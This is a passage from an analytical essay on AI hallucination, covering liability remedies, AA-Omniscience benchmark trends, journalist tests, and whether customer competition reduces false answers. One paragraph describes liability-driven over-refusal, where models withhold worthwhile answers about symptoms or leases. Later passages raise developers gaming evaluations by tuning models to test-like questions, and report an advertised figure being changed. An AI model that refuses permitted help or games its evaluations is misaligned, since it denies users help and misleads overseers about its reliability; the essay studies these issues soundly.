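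One remedy is to multiply the damages. If one victim in ten wins, making the developer pay ten times the harm restores its incentive to prevent errors. But a court would have to estimate how many victims never sue, and US courts usually reserve punitive damages for behaviour worse than ordinary carelessness. A limit on error rates, enforced by testing, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on victims suing.

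Victims can also be better than users at noticing errors. The Aachen doctor knew that the allegation wasn't about him, and an opposing lawyer has an incentive to look up a suspicious citation. Liability is therefore likely to add pressure where false answers injure people who can recognise them, but it adds much less where a patient never learns that a better diagnosis was available.

Developers may also respond to liability by adding warnings instead of improving their models. A disclaimer costs almost nothing, and OpenAI's warnings helped its defence in the Walters case. But the Munich court did not accept that users' ability to check sources excused Google, and EU product liability law prevents manufacturers from excluding their liability by contract.

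Developers can also take on more liability than the law requires. De Chiara and colleagues point to Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output. They argue that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to preventing infringement. A similar promise about false answers would be more convincing than an advertised hallucination rate, because false answers would cost the company money.

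Refusals are a more serious problem. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user but earns the developer only 0.1, while a wrong answer does 5 units of harm. The best policy would be to answer whenever the model is at least 83% sure. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would want the model to be at least 98% sure, so it would withhold many answers worth giving. The model would hallucinate less, but it might refuse to help people who had questions about a symptom or a lease.

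Liability alone would make developers too cautious, but competition limits this caution because users notice refusals, and a developer whose model refuses too often would lose customers to other chatbots. The developer would still pay damages for some of the errors its customers missed, so liability could offset some of competition's bias towards bold models.

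## Whether hallucination has fallen, and whether competition is the cause

Language models give fewer false answers than they did a year ago, on the main public test and on most of their developers' own measures. But the improvement has been uneven, and competition for customers is one of several possible causes.

### A year of scores on one test

AA-Omniscience provides the clearest record, although it goes back only to November 2025. A model's net score is its right answers minus its wrong ones, per 100 questions. When the benchmark launched, Jackson and colleagues found that only three models scored above zero. The table shows the model with the highest net score at launch, later that month, and in copies of the leaderboard from 24 April, 5 September and 1 November 2026.

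| Date | Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, launch | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Later that month | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 53% | 41% | 88% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 65% or less | 21% or less | 60% or less |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 11% |

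The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Several of the other percentages were calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point. The published scores give only upper limits for Astra.

The last step, from 44 to 54, is hard to measure because Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026, which removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so the rise may understate the improvement. But Claude Fable 5.1, the only model in the top three both before and after the change, went up from 43 to 46, so the new version doesn't seem to be harder for every top model.

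Google and Anthropic improved in different ways. Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly and 41% wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. If Carbon had guessed as often as Gemini 3 Pro on questions it couldn't answer correctly, it would have got about 36% of all the questions wrong. So nearly all of the drop in Google's wrong answers came from guessing less.

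Anthropic's most accurate model, Fable 5.1, answers 68% of questions correctly and 22% wrongly, compared with 36% and 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus. The hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, rose from 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus to about 69% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 gives fewer wrong answers overall only because it answers more questions correctly.

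### Bold and cautious models on sale together

The leading models haven't converged on a low hallucination rate. In the November copy, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. Its net score was too low for the top three, so it can't have got more than about 48% of the questions right, and it got between 2% and 4% wrong. Fable 5.1 got 68 of every 100 questions right and 22 wrong, which happens to match the invented bold model exactly. Argon may be close to the invented cautious model.

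Gemini 4 Carbon is a better compromise for many people. Per 100 questions, it gives about 9 fewer right answers than Fable 5.1, but 17 fewer wrong ones. On this test, it is the better choice for anyone if a wrong answer hurts them more than about half as much as a right one helps them.

In April 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard kept by Jackson and colleagues, at 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 2 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones than Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, it still came first on Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, and OpenAI charged roughly twice as much per token for it as for GPT-5.4.

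OpenAI improved after that, and by 5 September Jackson and colleagues ranked its GPT-6 Astra first on net score. But its models have got worse before. In 2025, o4-mini hallucinated in 48% of responses on one of OpenAI's internal tests, three times as often as the older o1, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*.

### Measures closer to ordinary use

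AA-Omniscience tests models on hard questions without web search. Its error rates are much higher than those in daily use, because most people ask easier questions and chatbots can look up many of the answers. It also doesn't measure errors that search introduces, such as misreading a page or relying on a false one.

Developers can test their models on real conversations. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5's reasoning version with web search were wrong, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. The share of responses with at least one major false claim fell from 22.0% for o3 to 4.8% for GPT-5. GPT-5 made an average of 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 made 7.7, so GPT-5 didn't reduce errors by saying much less.

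Later results don't neatly continue that trend. Aigazine reports that in the system card for GPT-5.2 (the document that a developer publishes about a model's testing), the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made false claims at rates of 1.1%, 1.5% and 0.8%, so GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than GPT-5. The earlier chart gave GPT-5 a higher rate of false claims, 4.5%, but a lower share of responses with a major error, 4.8% compared with 7.3% in the system card. OpenAI must have changed something about the test, so only comparisons within one set of results are safe.

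Different tests can also give opposite impressions of closely related models. In May 2026, just after GPT-5.5 did poorly on AA-Omniscience, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's default model. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. Both results could be right, because the Instant version is a different product and a model can improve on common questions while still guessing at obscure ones.

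OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates don't represent normal use.

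This test also includes only conversations in which somebody noticed an error, a bias that matters more for the argument about competition. Graders may find other errors in those conversations, but the test will omit any type of question on which ChatGPT misleads people without their ever noticing. A developer could keep raising its score on such a test without improving on those questions.

Buyers can easily misread the figures that companies advertise. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark seems to measure false claims about the model's own abilities, such as saying it can open a file when it can't, rather than false claims about the world. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI had changed Astra's figure from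 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI said it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimate. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of test items.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. Yet Fable 5.1, a later Anthropic model, gives a false answer to more than two-thirds of the AA-Omniscience questions it doesn't get right.

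### Tests by journalists

Outside testers have less access to real conversations, but they have no product to sell. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published the largest test of news answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Those problems include bad sourcing, so the closest figure to an error rate is the 20% of answers with major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

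Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. Copilot gave the wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary elections because it ignored the vote held in May 2025.

The BBC had run a smaller test in February 2025. A copy of its later press release on drwebdomain.blog (2025) describes some improvement between the two rounds, but a high level of errors in both. Assistants declined some questions in the first round but none in the second, according to Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*. Competition would produce this change if the market punished visible refusals more than hidden errors, but better search tools would produce it too. The EBU and BBC complain in their report that developers "have not prioritized this issue".

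EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research, but it doesn't seem to have published another round in 2026. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish research organisation, Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, repeated the test in Poland and presented similar results in January 2026. That was only a few months after the international round, and in a different language, so we can't learn much about the trend from it.

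A newer test had more encouraging results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected the premise. On average, chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test used deliberately planted false premises, so its failure rate isn't comparable with the broadcasters' 20%.

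### Whether customers moved to models that hallucinate less

If customers choose models by their hallucination rates, companies with lower rates should gain users or revenue at the expense of the others. Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates at the launch of AA-Omniscience, and the company had been winning business customers, but Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of those gains to coding. A company that buys Claude to write software may not know or care how often the model makes up facts about other subjects, such as law.

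Votes on Arena, a site where people compare the answers of unnamed models, fit the optimistic view slightly better. On 27 April 2026, GPT-5.5 ranked seventh for text, and Claude Opus models held the top places in most categories. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%, so voters tended to favour a company whose model guessed less. But voters probably had broader reasons for preferring Claude, because GPT-5.5 ranked even lower, ninth, for building websites, where factual recall hardly matters.

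Total use shows whether errors drive people away from chatbots altogether. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, the Reuters Institute's 2026 report put the share of people who get news from chatbots each week at 10%, up from 7%. Among users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Only 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through to the original source.

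The broadcasters' findings evidently didn't stop that growth. Users may not have noticed the errors, or they may have noticed some and accepted them for the sake of speed. Thirty-nine percent said AI was faster than other ways of getting news, and Reeves (2026) takes the view stated in the title of *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. Growth in total use also can't show whether people moved from less accurate chatbots to more accurate ones.

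The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose Anthropic gained customers after releasing Fable 5.1. Those customers would have moved to a model with a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus, because it guesses more, but a lower error rate, because it gives fewer false answers. Users experience the false answers, so error rates are the better figures to compare with market shares.

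### Why a correlation wouldn't settle it

Even a close match between falling error rates and rising market shares could have other explanations. A new model usually differs from the old one in many ways. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports that it is also much better at mathematics, coding and using a computer. Any of those improvements could explain a gain in customers, and the higher price could explain a loss. A company can also gain users by making its chatbot the default on a phone or in a search engine.

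A company that gains customers has more money for training and more flagged conversations to learn from, so its popularity may be a cause of its lower error rate rather than a result.

Errors may also fall as a by-product of other improvements. General capability was rising long before AA-Omniscience existed. On an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, the score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 133 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024. A model that knows more has to guess less often, and web search reduces guessing further. These improvements are enough to explain the fall in wrong answers between Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.1.

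The Decoder notes that larger models tend to be more accurate on Artificial Analysis's test but don't have lower hallucination rates. Google's rate fell almost entirely because its models abstained more, so the fall probably reflects a deliberate change in training. The timing suggests that publicity may have prompted the change. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both had hallucination rates of 88%, which became public when Artificial Analysis began testing for hallucination. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* drew attention to an even higher rate, 91%, for a smaller Google model. Google's next leading model had a rate of 50%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11%.

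This is probably the best available evidence that outside pressure can reduce guessing, but it comes from one company. OpenAI faced the same published test, and its rate rose from about 80% for GPT-5 to 86% for GPT-5.5 before falling. Google may have responded to business buyers, bad publicity, lawsuits or its own researchers' concerns, and only the first involves customers choosing between products. Models with very high rates also have the most room to improve. And Google could have taught its models to be cautious on questions that look like the test, which would help users much less than the scores suggest.

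### Evidence that would isolate customers' choices

To isolate the effect of customers' choices, researchers need a case where information about errors changes but the products don't. The launch of AA-Omniscience came close, because it gave buyers hallucination rates for models already on sale with known prices. Researchers with usage records could compare how usage changed in the weeks around the launch for models that did unexpectedly badly and models that did unexpectedly well. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 the week before, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro the same month, so customers had other reasons to switch.

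An experiment could avoid this problem. A website that offers many models could show hallucination rates beside their names to a random half of its visitors. Any difference between the two groups' choices would be due to the display. Erlei and colleagues did something similar on a small scale with accuracy labels in a laboratory market, but the systems were simulated, and participants were not deciding whether to give up a familiar chatbot.

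A display experiment measures how people respond when they are told about errors. To test whether they respond to errors they notice themselves, an experiment has to vary the errors. A developer could give a random half of its users a version that guesses less, without telling them, and count how many in each half still use the model months later.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose people ask 20 questions a week, catch one false answer in ten, and use a version with an error rate of either 4% or 2%. After 12 weeks, they will have caught an average of about one false answer at the 4% rate and half as many at the 2% rate. If each caught error drives away one user in a hundred, and a fifth of users leave within 12 weeks for other reasons, the two groups' losses will differ by only about half a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical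 standard, the developer would need about 110,000 users in each group. That is easy for companies with very popular chatbots, such as OpenAI or Google, but nearly impossible for outside researchers.

Another approach is to compare how fast different errors have fallen. Errors that users notice should fall faster than errors they miss if customers' reactions drive improvement, but at similar rates if larger models and better search drive it. OpenAI's two measures for Astra, which count flagged errors and all errors in the same conversations, nearly make this comparison, but they would overstate the effect of complaints. Every flagged error is one that an earlier model made, so a new model that was no better overall would still avoid some of them by luck. In a fairer test, experts would check a random sample of ordinary conversations, flagged or not, and sort the errors by how easily a user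 could have caught them.
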